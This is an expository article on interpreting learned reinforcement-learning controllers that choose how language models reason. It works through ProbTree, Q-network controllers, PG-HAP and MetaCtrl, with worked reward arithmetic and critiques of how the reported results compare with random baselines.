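# Interpretability of learned policies that control language model reasoning

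## What is a reasoning controller, and what would it mean to explain one?

Before answering a question, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) can search documents, break the question into smaller ones, run a calculator, or write out its working. The *controller* is the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the *reasoner* is the language model it directs. Some controllers are fixed rules written by a programmer, such as "always search, then answer". Others are trained, often by reinforcement learning, and come with no statement of the rule they follow. Interpretability research on controllers tries to recover that rule in a form people can use, and to check that the controller actually follows it.

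### One question and three ways to answer it

Researchers call "In which city did the painter of *The Night Watch* die?" a multi-hop question because the answer joins two facts: Rembrandt painted the picture, and he died in Amsterdam. The reasoner may have both facts in memory, but it may also give a plausible but wrong answer, such as Leiden, Rembrandt's birthplace. The controller can let the reasoner answer from memory, have it look up documents, or split the question into "Who painted *The Night Watch*?" and "Where did Rembrandt die?"

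These options are the controller's *actions*. The *state* is the information the controller has when it chooses, which might include the wording of the question, the probability the reasoner gave to a draft answer, the documents found so far and the number of calls already made. A *policy* maps each state to an action or, very often, to a probability for each action, from which the system draws one. The *reward* is a numerical score for the outcome, computed from a formula the designers wrote.

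Reinforcement learning uses rewards to learn a policy by trial and error. The controller starts by choosing actions more or less at random. After each attempt, the training algorithm compares the reward with the expected reward. Some algorithms keep a running estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each state, and the finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the probabilities directly, raising them for actions that preceded a better than average reward. Nobody labels the correct action at any step. Since the reward often arrives only with the final answer, the algorithm has to spread credit over every action before it, including any that did nothing useful.

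Invented numbers for the Rembrandt question illustrate this. Answering from memory takes one call to the reasoner. Looking up takes two, one to write the search query and one to read the results. Splitting takes four: one to split the question, one for each half and one to combine the answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of 0.1 per call. Suppose also that on questions like this the reasoner is right 60% of the time from memory, 75% after looking up and 90% after splitting. The average rewards are then 0.50, 0.55 and 0.50, so training should push the policy towards looking up. With a penalty of 0.02 per call, the averages are 0.58, 0.71 and 0.82, and splitting is best. With a penalty of 0.2, they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10, and answering from memory is best.

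The question and the reasoner were the same in those cases, so part of the reason for an action can be a number that the designers chose before training and that doesn't appear in the state. The reward also scores outcomes without determining which cues the policy uses to achieve them. If long questions, rare names and low confidence mostly occur together in the training data, a policy can earn about the same reward by relying on any of them. Explaining the policy therefore requires examining the policy itself, even when the reward formula is known.

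### Where the policy sits

In the simplest arrangement, the policy is a small network beside a frozen reasoner, whose weights do not change during training. The state is then a fixed list of numbers. Bahloul and Malberg (2025), in *From Roots to Rewards*, built a controller of this kind for multi-hop questions and listed the interpretability of learned policies among its limitations.

The controller can instead be a second language model. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains one to issue short commands to a frozen reasoner. The controller's state is all the text so far, which nobody can lay out as a table of features, but an observer can still see each command and exactly where it was issued.

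The reasoner can also be its own controller. It decides to search by writing a marker that opens a query, and decides to stop working by writing the marker that begins the answer. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained Llama models in this way to decide how much working to write. The same weights then hold the facts about Rembrandt, the grammar of English and the policy for when to search, so an investigator who wants to study the policy first has to find it.

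Size alone doesn't show which of these arrangements is easiest to explain. A small network can combine its forty inputs in a way that nobody can follow, and a large model may turn out to follow a simple rule, such as searching whenever a question contains a date. The controller's location determines which tools an investigator can use: tabulating inputs, rewriting text, or looking at the activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it runs).

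### A log, a rule and a cause

People who call such a system transparent may mean that it provides an *action log*, a *decision rule* or a *causal account*. An action log records what the controller did. A decision rule is a statement that a person can read and apply to predict what the controller will do next. A causal account identifies what in the state or inside the network produced the choice. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST (2023), the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction, in which transparency can cover "what happened", explainability "how" a decision came about, and interpretability "why", including its meaning for the user. These categories match the first three only loosely, because a meaning that satisfies a user may not identify a cause.

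Even a complete and accurate log of a controller's actions isn't enough to identify the rule behind them. Suppose a controller has handled 200 questions, splitting every question longer than twelve words and answering the rest from memory. The rule "split if longer than twelve words" reproduces all 200 actions. But if the reasoner's confidence happened to be below one half on every long question and above it on every short one, "split if confidence is below one half" reproduces them too. Suppose the next question is "In which city did the man who painted the large and famous picture known as *The Night Watch* die?" It has nineteen words, and the reasoner's confidence is well above one half. The first rule would split the question and the second would answer it from memory, but both fit the log equally well.

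A rule that predicts the controller's actions well also may not identify their cause. Suppose the controller responds to the reasoner's confidence. The length rule might still predict 95% of its actions for months, because long questions keep being the hard ones, but trimming words from a hard question would not change the action. Finding the cause requires an intervention. The original Rembrandt question has eleven words and asks the same thing as the padded version, so an investigator can submit both and compare the controller's actions. The extra words may also have lowered the reasoner's confidence, so the investigator would have to measure that before attributing a different action to length.

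### Fidelity, faithfulness and simulatability

When a policy is too complicated to read, researchers often fit a simpler model to its behaviour, such as a decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions ending in an action. The simpler model is called a *surrogate policy*. Its *fidelity* is the share of states where it chooses the same action as the original. If the two agree on 940 of 1,000 states, fidelity is 94%.

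That figure means little without a baseline. If the controller looks things up in 900 of those 1,000 states, the rule "always look up" already has 90% fidelity, so a more complex surrogate should be judged mainly on the other 100. Fidelity also depends on which states are tested, and a surrogate that does well on common questions may fail on the unusual ones where an explanation matters most. If the controller picks its actions at random according to set probabilities, fidelity also has an upper limit. In a state where it splits 60% of the time and looks up 40%, no surrogate can match more than 60% of its choices on average, and chance is part of the reason it split on any given occasion.

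*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what actually produced the action. For example, a reasoner might write "I am not certain where Rembrandt died, so I will search" in its *reasoning trace*, the text it produces before an answer or action. If it searches on every question that mentions a painter, whether or not it is certain, the stated reason is plausible but unfaithful. The length rule above has high fidelity, but it would also be unfaithful if someone offered it as the reason for an action.

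*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses *simulatability* to mean transparency of the entire model, as opposed to its separate parts or its training algorithm. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a model is simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input, and decision trees meet this standard when their depth is limited. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that nobody can work out the result of a very large number of rules by thought alone, even if each rule is simple. A surrogate tree with four thousand leaves might therefore reach 99% fidelity and still be too large to help anyone understand the policy.

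For a controller, the natural test is to show people a state and ask them for the next action, but there is no agreed protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that scored answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and mentions earlier work that measured how far people's numerical estimates were from the true output. The time allowed also matters, because someone with pencil, paper and plenty of time can simulate much that an operator watching a live system cannot.

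### When another step of thought is worth taking

Besides finding out what a controller does, people need a separate standard for judging whether its behavior is sensible. An old one comes from *metareasoning*, which is reasoning about how to reason. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good separately proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the final decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it between 1988 and 1991 and applied it to a program that played Othello. The program must decide which move to play (the object-level decision) and which lines of play to examine before moving (the metalevel decision).

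The central quantity is the *value of computation*. Write *b* for what the system currently believes, *c* for a possible computation and *b′* for what it would believe afterwards. In the form that De Sabbata and colleagues give:

VOC(*c*, *b*) = expected value of the best choice under *b′* − value of the best choice under *b* − cost(*c*)

The system should perform the computation with the highest value, and stop and act once none is above zero. A computation that cannot improve the answer has no benefit, even if its result is informative. With the earlier numbers and a penalty of 0.1 per call, looking up raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 75% and takes one extra call, so its value is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. Splitting adds 30 points but takes three extra calls, so its value is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. If the reasoner had been right 70% of the time from memory, looking up would have gained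 only 0.05 for the same 0.10 penalty, and the system should have answered at once.

This arithmetic can mislead a controller on multi-hop questions. Suppose each call carries a penalty of 0.02, so that splitting the question is well worth it. The first half of the split, finding out who painted the picture, may leave the reasoner no better at naming the city. A controller that looks only one step ahead will skip this step because, judged as if it were the last, it brings a penalty and no benefit. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this short-sighted rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy computes too. The reverse doesn't hold, and the rule tends to stop too early because changing the reasoner's answer often takes more than one step.

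Looking all the way ahead usually takes too much computation, so researchers have turned to learning. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) used the fact that the true value of computing lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate: the benefit of one more step and the benefit of learning everything. Their policy is a weighted mix of such quantities minus a penalty for computing, and training only has to find the weights. On a problem of when to stop gathering evidence, it came within 5.19% of the optimum at every penalty they tried. The quantities in the mix are also interpretable. The one-step benefit alone accounted for the exact value of computing when the penalty was high, and the benefit of learning everything contributed more when it was low.

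In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) did without hand-designed components and trained a small network with a memory to choose among snack foods, with a penalty for each look at an item. Like the optimal policy, the network learned to look more at items it had examined less, and to neglect the worst of three items as evidence accumulated. They could make this comparison because the task is small enough to work out the optimal policy. Nobody can do that for open-ended questions put to a language model, so we can usually check only whether effort changes in the right direction (more where it should help, less where it uses more resources), not whether each action is exactly right.

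Psychologists use the theory to describe people. *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) proposed that people learn to predict how well each of their mental strategies will perform and choose the one with the best trade-off between benefit and effort. Four new experiments supported the model's distinctive predictions. This is close to a controller's job, since a controller chooses how to work (by answering, retrieving or splitting) as well as how much work to do.

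De Sabbata and colleagues turned the standard into a reward. They measured the usefulness of a stretch of working by how much it increased the log-probability of the correct answer, then subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). They sampled four stretches of working per question, kept those that scored above the average for that question, trained the model on them and repeated the process. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 63.5% accuracy with about 146 tokens of output, compared with 61.9% and about 215 tokens for a method that rewards only correct answers. Its working was also shorter on questions that the original model could answer without any. The reward is calculated from the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when in use, so it must rely on some cue to recognise these questions. The accuracy and token counts don't identify that cue.

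Other models fall well short of the standard. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each question showed its point value, and one token budget covered the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order presented (average correlation 0.68) and used fewer tokens on later ones. Point values were almost uncorrelated with which question they attempted first (−0.03 to −0.09). When asked to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct more of it to the questions worth more points.

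Here, behaviour alone yields a decision rule that anyone can apply, which is to start at the top and keep going, though this is a poor strategy for an exam. Because the researchers shuffled the order and assigned points at random, they also have fair evidence about what drives the choice, even though they did not look inside the models.

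## What can be learned from a small controller that chooses to answer, retrieve or decompose?

The controller that Bahloul and Malberg trained is about as easy to inspect as a learned controller can be, so it should be among the easiest to explain. It is a small network outside the reasoner, with a handful of named actions, a fixed list of inputs and a one-line reward formula.

The controller was meant to speed up ProbTree, a method for answering multi-hop questions introduced in *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). ProbTree picks its answers by an explicit rule, which makes it a useful comparison for the policy that replaced it.

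### ProbTree runs every option and keeps the most confident answer

ProbTree has the language model write out a tree of sub-questions. For the Rembrandt question, the top of the tree would be "In which city did the painter of *The Night Watch* die?" The sub-questions below it would be "Who painted *The Night Watch*?" and "Where did #1 die?", where #1 stands for the first answer. The system then works from the bottom of the tree to the top, trying up to three strategies at each question. *Closed-book* answering uses only what the model remembers. *Open-book* answering adds retrieved paragraphs. *Child aggregation* reasons from the answers to the sub-questions, so it is available only for questions that have them.

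Each strategy produces a short explanation along with its answer. The confidence score *s* is the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of that explanation, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

*s* = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ⱼ | earlier tokens, question, context)

ProbTree scores each candidate answer by confidence and keeps the one with the highest score. A score of 0 would mean complete certainty about every token, and lower scores mean less confidence. Child aggregation, which builds an answer from the answers to sub-questions, can also fail because the split was bad or a sub-answer was wrong. Its score is therefore the average of the log-probability of the split, the scores of the sub-answers and the score of the final explanation.

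One test question was "Who is Philip III of Navarre's father-in-law?" Open-book answering retrieved paragraphs about several members of the family, identified the wrong wife and answered Charles III of Navarre, with a score of −0.101. Child aggregation had already established that Philip married Joan II and that her father was Louis X of France, so it correctly answered Louis X, with a score of −0.033. ProbTree kept this answer because its score was higher.

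Anyone with the three scores can apply this rule. It is also the actual cause of the selection, because the system compares only the scores. The rule doesn't explain why the model was more confident in one answer than another. Cao and colleagues tested whether the scores matter by picking one of the three answers at random instead. On three standard collections of multi-hop questions, F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 64.1 to 53.2 (HotpotQA), from 41.5 to 25.0 (MuSiQue) and from 71.8 to 52.0 (2WikiMultiHopQA, or 2Wiki).

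ProbTree's drawback is the number of calls it makes to the language model. Bahloul and Malberg counted about 900 calls for 100 questions, and most of them produced answers that ProbTree then threw away.

### Choosing before seeing the answers

The controller picks one strategy for each question and runs only that one. If it picks closed-book or open-book answering, that branch of the tree ends. If it picks decomposition, the system adds sub-questions and the controller chooses again for each. Some variants have extra actions, such as rewording a question before answering it, or *resampling*, which discards a set of sub-questions and generates another.

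The state is a list of numbers that includes the question's length and type, whether it has sub-questions and how many, its depth and position in the tree, and how often each strategy has succeeded. It also includes a *sentence embedding* from MiniLM, a small language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (typically 384) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Some variants add the log-probabilities, lengths, confidence scores and embeddings of the closed-book and open-book answers. The system must generate both answers to get these features, which reduces the computation saved.

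A *deep Q-network* turns the state *s* into one estimate of total reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each action *a*. In the standard method, each step of training moves the estimate towards a target:

target = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The training program stores past steps and trains the network on random batches of them. It calculates the targets with an older copy of the network so that they don't shift with every small adjustment to the current one.

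A deep Q-network normally takes the action with the highest value, but Bahloul and Malberg also describe their controller as drawing an action from a set of probabilities. In their example question, decomposition has a 50% chance, open-book answering 30% and closed-book answering 20%. They don't explain how the Q-values become probabilities. If the controller does draw at random, some of its choices are partly due to chance.

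### What the reward formula settles on its own

The reward for an answer is

*R* = α · sim − β · *c*

where *sim* is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the chosen answer and the correct one (1 means they point the same way), and *c* is the number of calls. Bahloul and Malberg trained each variant with three settings of α and β. To see what the settings do, take an invented example in which a direct answer has a similarity of 0.6 after 1 call, and decomposition reaches 0.9 after 5 calls.

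| Setting | α | β | Reward for direct answer | Reward for decomposition | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.55 | Decompose |
| Balanced | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Answer directly |
| Efficiency | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.55 | Answer directly |

Decomposition is better when the gain in similarity per extra call exceeds β/α, which is 0.025, 0.1 and 0.4 in the three settings. In this example, the gain is 0.3 over four extra calls, or 0.075 per call, so the better action changes between the first row and the second. Changing the call penalties in the Rembrandt example also changed the better action.

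Under the efficiency setting, a five-call decomposition scores higher than a single call only if the four extra calls raise similarity by more than 1.6. Similarity cannot exceed 1 and is rarely far below 0, so this practically never happens, however hard the question. A person can work this out from the formula without inspecting the network.

Similarity is also a rough measure of correctness. "Leiden" and "Amsterdam" are both Dutch cities, so their embeddings may be fairly close, and the wrong answer would still earn part of the reward. If wrong answers had an average similarity of 0.5 and right ones 1.0, raising the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90% would add only 0.15 to the average similarity. Under the balanced setting, that gain would justify one extra call but not two. At test time, Bahloul and Malberg instead had another language model judge each answer right or wrong, so a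 policy could earn a high reward and still do poorly on the test.

### What an observer can read from the network

The Q-values can be read directly, but Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* that a single Q-value does not show the advantages and disadvantages behind a preference. The 1.55 in the first row of the table is 1.80 for similarity minus 0.25 for calls, but a very different pair of numbers could give the same total. They studied learning a separate Q-value for each type of reward and adding these to get the total. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a way to inspect the trade-offs between actions, but adds that people need further steps before they can act on such explanations. The method would suit the formula α · sim − β · *c*, which already has two meaningful parts. Bahloul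 and Malberg learned only the total, but an investigator could still estimate the parts by running the finished policy many times and recording similarity and calls separately.

Anderson and colleagues tested the idea on 124 people with no training in AI, who watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing six types of predicted reward, some saw maps of which parts of the screen affected the agent's estimates, some saw both and some saw neither. All of them then described how the agent worked. People who had seen the bars described it better than people who had not, although only the group with both aids did significantly better than the group with neither.

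Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy losses from hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. This flaw was hard to spot from the agent's moves because it seemed to attack its own side only when it had no other option. A question-answering controller could have a similar flaw. If it overestimated how many calls decomposition takes, it would avoid decomposing, and its log would look like that of a controller that had correctly learned that decomposition was useless.

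The named inputs are of limited help in explaining the controller's choices. An investigator could change only the recorded length of a question and see whether the Q-values change. But the sentence embedding may also carry information about length, so the network could respond to length through the embedding even if changing the length entry had no effect. The embedding may also reflect the topic, the phrasing and any unusual names, and none of its numbers has a meaning of its own. For a single choice, an observer may be able to establish only that decomposition scored, say, 0.2 higher than retrieval and that most of the difference came from the embedding, without learning which feature of the question was responsible. A decision tree fitted to the policy would have the same problem if it had to branch on the embedding's numbers.

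A controller's named features may also have no effect on its decisions. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained several *routers*, which are controllers that choose which language model should answer. Two of the routers used features a person can understand, such as question length, punctuation and the presence of question words. The smallest of four models was the correct choice for 79.3% of the training examples, and the standard routers learned to choose it every time. Control runs with random features and with shuffled labels confirmed that the imbalance alone caused this. Explaining any of those routers' decisions by its input features would therefore have been wrong. The routers learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so this isn't evidence that the Q-networks ignore their inputs too. Similar control runs would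 take little compute, but Bahloul and Malberg don't report any.

They inspect the policies only by counting how often the controllers used each action. Under the efficiency setting the controllers mostly answered directly, and under the high-accuracy setting they decomposed and resampled more, as the formula predicts. The counts also vary with the type of network. The basic network, which sees only the question and its place in the tree, relied heavily on direct answers. A variant that replaced it with a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) strongly favoured decomposition, especially on HotpotQA. Both received the same state and had the same actions and the same three reward settings, so their choices must depend partly on the network's design or on how training happened to go.

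### Most of the learned policies did worse than random choice

Besides ProbTree, Bahloul and Malberg compared their networks with a controller that chose at random and with a hand-built *greedy solver*. The greedy solver tries the strategies in a fixed order, for example closed-book, then open-book, then child aggregation. After each answer, a classifier uses log-probabilities to predict whether the answer is right. The solver stops if the prediction is yes and otherwise tries the next strategy. A person can follow this sequence and see where it stopped, but each classifier is harder to interpret because it is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote.

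The table gives accuracy in percent when training and testing used the same collection of questions. The ranges cover the three reward settings.

| Controller | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbTree | 71.4 | 74.6 | 44.8 |
| Greedy solver | 70.4 | 77.0 | 44.2 |
| Random choice | 62.4 | 59.8 | 31.4 |
| Basic Q-network | 58.6–60.4 | 53.4–57.0 | 26.0–26.6 |
| Transformer | 61.0–69.2 | 48.8–57.0 | 24.2–26.8 |
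| Q-network that also sees both answers | 58.2–61.2 | 53.0–54.4 | 26.2–27.4 |
| With rewording | 56.2–60.2 | 53.6–56.4 | 25.0–27.0 |
| With resampling | 52.2–69.6 | 52.6–75.6 | 28.2–45.0 |

Of the 45 learned results behind these ranges, 40 are below random choice. The exceptions are one Transformer result and four with resampling, including 75.6% on 2Wiki and 45.0% on MuSiQue. Bahloul and Malberg write that the random controller performs worst on all three collections, but their figures contradict this. They also present the MuSiQue result as better than every alternative, but it is 0.2 points above ProbTree, a difference of one question if the test set has 500 questions, as ProbTree's test sets do.

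The learned controllers fell further behind the greedy solver when they were trained on one collection of questions and tested on another. The greedy solver beat the best learned controller in all six pairings, by between 2.8 and 9.4 points. Its smallest lead was 74.4% to 71.6%, with training on HotpotQA and testing on 2Wiki, and its largest was 46.0% to 36.6%, with training on 2Wiki and testing on MuSiQue. The comparison favours the learned controllers, since it takes the best of 15 learned results for each pairing.

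Some of this could be chance, because each accuracy figure has a margin of error of around four points either way, and each collection has only one random score to compare the others with. Still, most of the learned results are lower than the random score on all three collections.

The penalty for calls can't be the whole explanation either. It could explain why a controller trained for efficiency gives up some accuracy, but 12 of the 15 results under the high-accuracy setting are also below random choice. That setting gave the best or joint best accuracy in only 6 of 15 comparisons, when 5 would be expected if the settings made no difference. The reward formula should be the most dependable part of any explanation of these policies, but it barely predicts their accuracy.

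Training is the most likely cause of the weak results. Missing information is a poor explanation, because one Q-network received the log-probabilities of both direct answers, much like the greedy solver, and still reached only 61.2% on HotpotQA. When Bahloul and Malberg trained on all three collections together, the resampling variant beat the random scores in all nine results, while the other variants did so in only 2 of 36. The resampling variant also reached 77.6% on 2Wiki, against 77.2% for the greedy solver.

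Other learned controllers have had similar trouble. In *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe*, Paul (2026) trained controllers to choose among 729 named configurations of a frozen model, covering the prompt, tools, memory, planning, checking and number of steps. On HotpotQA with Anthropic's Haiku model, two standard learning methods reached 24% and 23%, compared with 22% for random choice and 39% for one fixed configuration with automatically selected examples. Each run had at most 60 attempts, far too few to try every configuration. On a tool-use task, Paul extended training to 300 attempts, but the controllers levelled off between 61% and 65%, while the fixed configuration scored 96%. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods across 21 datasets and 33 models and found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

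### What is an explanation worth when the policy is no better than chance?

A policy can be completely predictable and still score below random choice. For example, a controller that answers every question from memory follows a one-line rule, but on questions where retrieval and decomposition help, it will do worse than a controller that picks among the three actions at random. An explanation of this policy could be complete, faithful and easy to follow without helping anyone learn when to decompose a question.

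Knowing why a controller makes its choices would be useful to someone trying to repair it. In an early test by Paul, one controller failed all of its first five tool-use tasks. It kept choosing a configuration that forbade tools, because every configuration started with an estimated value of zero and the software broke the tie by taking the first one on the list. Someone who saw only the configuration's name might have concluded that the controller had settled on never using tools. Once Paul knew the cause, he could fix the problem by starting with high estimates and breaking ties at random.

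People may mistake an explanation of the controller's choice for a justification of it. "It searched because the question names an obscure painter" sounds sensible and might even be true of one of these Q-networks. Reading it would probably make a user trust the system more, even though choosing actions at random would have produced the right answer more often.

Before explaining individual choices, it makes sense to check that matching actions to questions helps at all. One can compare the policy with the best single action applied to every question, and with a controller that picks actions at random in the same proportions as the policy. If the policy answers directly 50% of the time, retrieves 30% and decomposes 20%, the random controller does the same without looking at the question. A policy that scores no higher than this controller has learned, at best, a good mix of actions. The random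 controller in Bahloul and Malberg's study did not use the policy's proportions, so a policy could score below it because of a poor mix of actions, poor matching to questions, or both.

The resampling variant is the best of the learned policies, and resampling is the action it uses most, so it most needs to be compared with a controller that always resamples. Nobody has made that comparison. If that controller also reached 75.6% on 2Wiki, a second attempt at splitting the question would explain the policy's success, and the network's many inputs would have little to do with it.

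## Do the names and frequencies of a controller's actions explain its choices?

Bahloul and Malberg examined their policies by counting how often each action was used, as other researchers often do. When the actions have names like "decompose" and "verify", a log of them reads like an account of someone working through a problem, and many papers call the controller interpretable for that reason. The papers on two controllers from 2026, PG-HAP and MetaCtrl, report detailed counts, along with test runs that help explain the patterns in them.

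### A planner with nine named steps

*Policy-Guided Stepwise Action Planning for Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents PG-HAP, which directs a frozen reasoner one step at a time. Its nine actions are to analyse the problem, decompose it, recall knowledge, reason directly, continue reasoning, write code, fix code, verify, and give the final answer. Each action has its own prompt template. The reasoner receives the chosen action's template along with everything written so far, then writes the next passage.

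The policy itself is tiny. A frozen language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question, the earlier actions and their results, and turns them into a list of numbers, *h*. A single linear layer then gives the probability of each action:

*P*(action | state) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Each action's score is a sum of the numbers in *h*, weighted by that action's row of *W*, plus a constant from *b*. The softmax function turns the nine scores into probabilities. Training changes only *W* and *b*.

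The planner is a very simple learned policy, so it can respond only to properties of the text that a weighted sum can pick out of *h*. But the numbers in *h* don't correspond to named features, so the weights are no easier to interpret than those on the sentence embedding in Bahloul and Malberg's network. Zhou and colleagues instead base their account of the planner's behaviour on action counts.

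The planner learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues added two devices to stop it from repeating itself. One is a table of permitted transitions:

| After this action | The planner may choose |
|---|---|
| Analyse | Continue reasoning, decompose, write code, recall knowledge |
| Recall knowledge | Continue reasoning, decompose, write code |
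| Decompose | Continue reasoning, write code |
| Reason directly | Continue reasoning, verify, final answer |
| Write code | Continue reasoning, fix code, final answer |
| Continue reasoning | Verify, final answer |
| Fix code | Continue reasoning, final answer |
| Verify | Continue reasoning, verify again, final answer |

The software sets the probability of every other action to zero. It also limits the planner to four steps, and the fourth has to be the final answer.

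The other device is a bonus for variety. During training, the system makes *N* attempts and counts how many of them, *c*, used the same sequence of actions. Each attempt then earns

*u* = 1 − (*c* − 1)/(*N* − 1)

and its total reward is the correctness score plus 0.1 × *u*. With eight attempts, a sequence that appears only once earns the full 0.1, a sequence that appears four times earns about 0.06, and if all eight are the same, none of them earns anything extra.

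### How much of the pattern came from the table?

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PG-HAP's most common sequence, used on 59.1% of questions, was to analyse, continue reasoning and give the final answer. On another 19.5%, it went from direct reasoning to the final answer. It added a verification step between those two on 9.6%, and followed an analysis with a decomposition on 9.4%.

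Zhou and colleagues compare this with two earlier planners that settle the whole plan before the reasoner starts. HiAR-ICL, which retrieves stored plans, used its most common plan on 75.1% of questions, and DOTS, which predicts a plan for each question, did so on 77.6%. They call this *action-sequence collapse* because the planner does nearly the same thing whatever the problem. They also criticise CoM, a prompting method that involves no training, because it sometimes repeated a step or jumped from analysis to the final answer without reasoning in between.

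The table rules out those particular faults, so their absence is not evidence that PG-HAP learned to avoid them. It also leaves the planner fewer decisions than the sequences suggest. For StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge, Zhou and colleagues removed the coding actions. On 7.3% of the questions, the sequence was recalling knowledge, decomposing the question, continuing to reason and giving the final answer. The planner chose only the first two steps. After decomposition, the table allowed only continued reasoning, and then the step limit forced the final answer.

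Zhou and colleagues also trained a planner without the table. With the 7-billion-parameter reasoner, it went from direct reasoning to the final answer on 98.79% of GSM8K questions. Removing the hand-written table therefore removed nearly all the readable structure, but accuracy only fell from 92.04% to 91.43%, or about eight questions out of 1,319. The table mattered more with a weaker 3-billion-parameter reasoner. Without it, 96.3% of questions involved a step that repeated itself, and accuracy fell by about three points.

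Removing the table had a slightly surprising effect, because the table already permitted the sequence that took over, direct reasoning followed by the final answer. The table must have changed what the planner learned, perhaps because an untrained planner without it tries many senseless sequences, such as verifying before there is anything to verify. Longer sequences would then fail more often early in training, and the planner would settle on the short one before finding the good long ones. Tracking the success rate of each sequence during training would test this explanation.

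### Does variety show adaptation?

CoM's most common sequence covered only 41.0% of questions, which made CoM the most varied of the four methods by this measure. It was also less accurate than PG-HAP on GSM8K (87.87% against 92.04%), and Zhou and colleagues describe much of its variety as redundancy. The share of the top sequence doesn't show whether a planner is adapting to the question or being inconsistent.

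The bonus makes PG-HAP's variety even harder to interpret, because on easy questions training mostly rewards sequences for being different. The larger reasoner gets 90.67% of GSM8K questions right without a planner, when told to think step by step. If all eight attempts at a question succeed, they have the same correctness score and differ only in how unusual their sequences were.

Zhou and colleagues describe the bonus in two ways. In their main text, it compares several attempts at one question, which rewards a planner for being unpredictable on that question. In their pseudocode, it compares attempts at different questions, which rewards a planner for treating questions differently, whether or not they need different treatment. A planner could earn either bonus without learning which questions benefit from analysis.

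During testing, the planner always takes its most probable action, so differences between its sequences must come from differences in the text. To check whether responding to the text is useful, Zhou and colleagues compared PG-HAP with the best single sequence applied to every question. They report 89.16% for that sequence on GSM8K and attribute PG-HAP's 2.88-point lead to adaptation.

The run without the table shows that 89.16% can't be the best score for a fixed sequence. That run used one sequence on 98.79% of questions and scored 91.43%. Even if the planner got all the remaining questions right, and the common sequence would have got them all wrong, using that sequence everywhere would still score 90.22%. Matching steps to questions therefore adds at most 1.8 points here, and probably closer to 0.6. PG-HAP does clearly beat a random choice among the permitted actions, which scored 84.51%.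 Most of Bahloul and Malberg's controllers did not clearly beat random choice.

PG-HAP also behaves differently on different kinds of task. It favours analysis on mathematics, while on StrategyQA it handled 38.4% of questions by recalling knowledge, continuing to reason and then giving the final answer. But Zhou and colleagues trained a separate planner on each dataset, so two planners that ignored the question and always used the sequence that did best in training could show the same contrast.

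The action names make it easy to infer reasons that nobody has measured. Zhou and colleagues interpret the 9.6% of GSM8K questions with a verification step as cases where the planner tried a direct solution, detected uncertainty and chose to verify it. That may be right, but testing it would require comparing the reasoner's confidence in solutions that were then verified with its confidence in those that weren't. Verification also doesn't guarantee a correction. In 34.8% of PG-HAP's 117 failures on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, a verification step left the error in place.

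The names can also make two sequences look more different than they are. The templates for "continue reasoning" and "reason directly" both include an instruction to carry on to the final answer. In one worked example, the reasoner calculates an annual salary of $57,500 under "continue reasoning", and the "final answer" step only repeats the number. The two most common sequences on GSM8K therefore differ mainly in whether the reasoner restates the problem before solving it.

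### A controller that mostly leaves the reasoner alone

MetaCtrl, the controller that Wen and colleagues trained to send commands to a frozen reasoner, has only four actions. The reasoner pauses at the end of a paragraph, and the controller picks one:

- *Continue* adds nothing.
- *Fast Think* adds a sentence asking for only the essential derivation.
- *Skip Think* asks for the minimum necessary reasoning and then the answer.
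- *Stop Think* states that the reasoning is sufficient and asks for a conclusion.

The commands contain nothing about the problem. The controller is a 4-billion-parameter language model that could in principle comment on its choices, but its instructions require one action and "no explanation", so the log contains no stated reasons.

Wen and colleagues wanted shorter reasoning without more mistakes, so their reward favours brevity only among correct answers. In the default setting, a wrong answer earns −1 however long it is. A right answer earns 1 + 0.5*e*, where

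*e* = (longest − *L*)/(longest − shortest)

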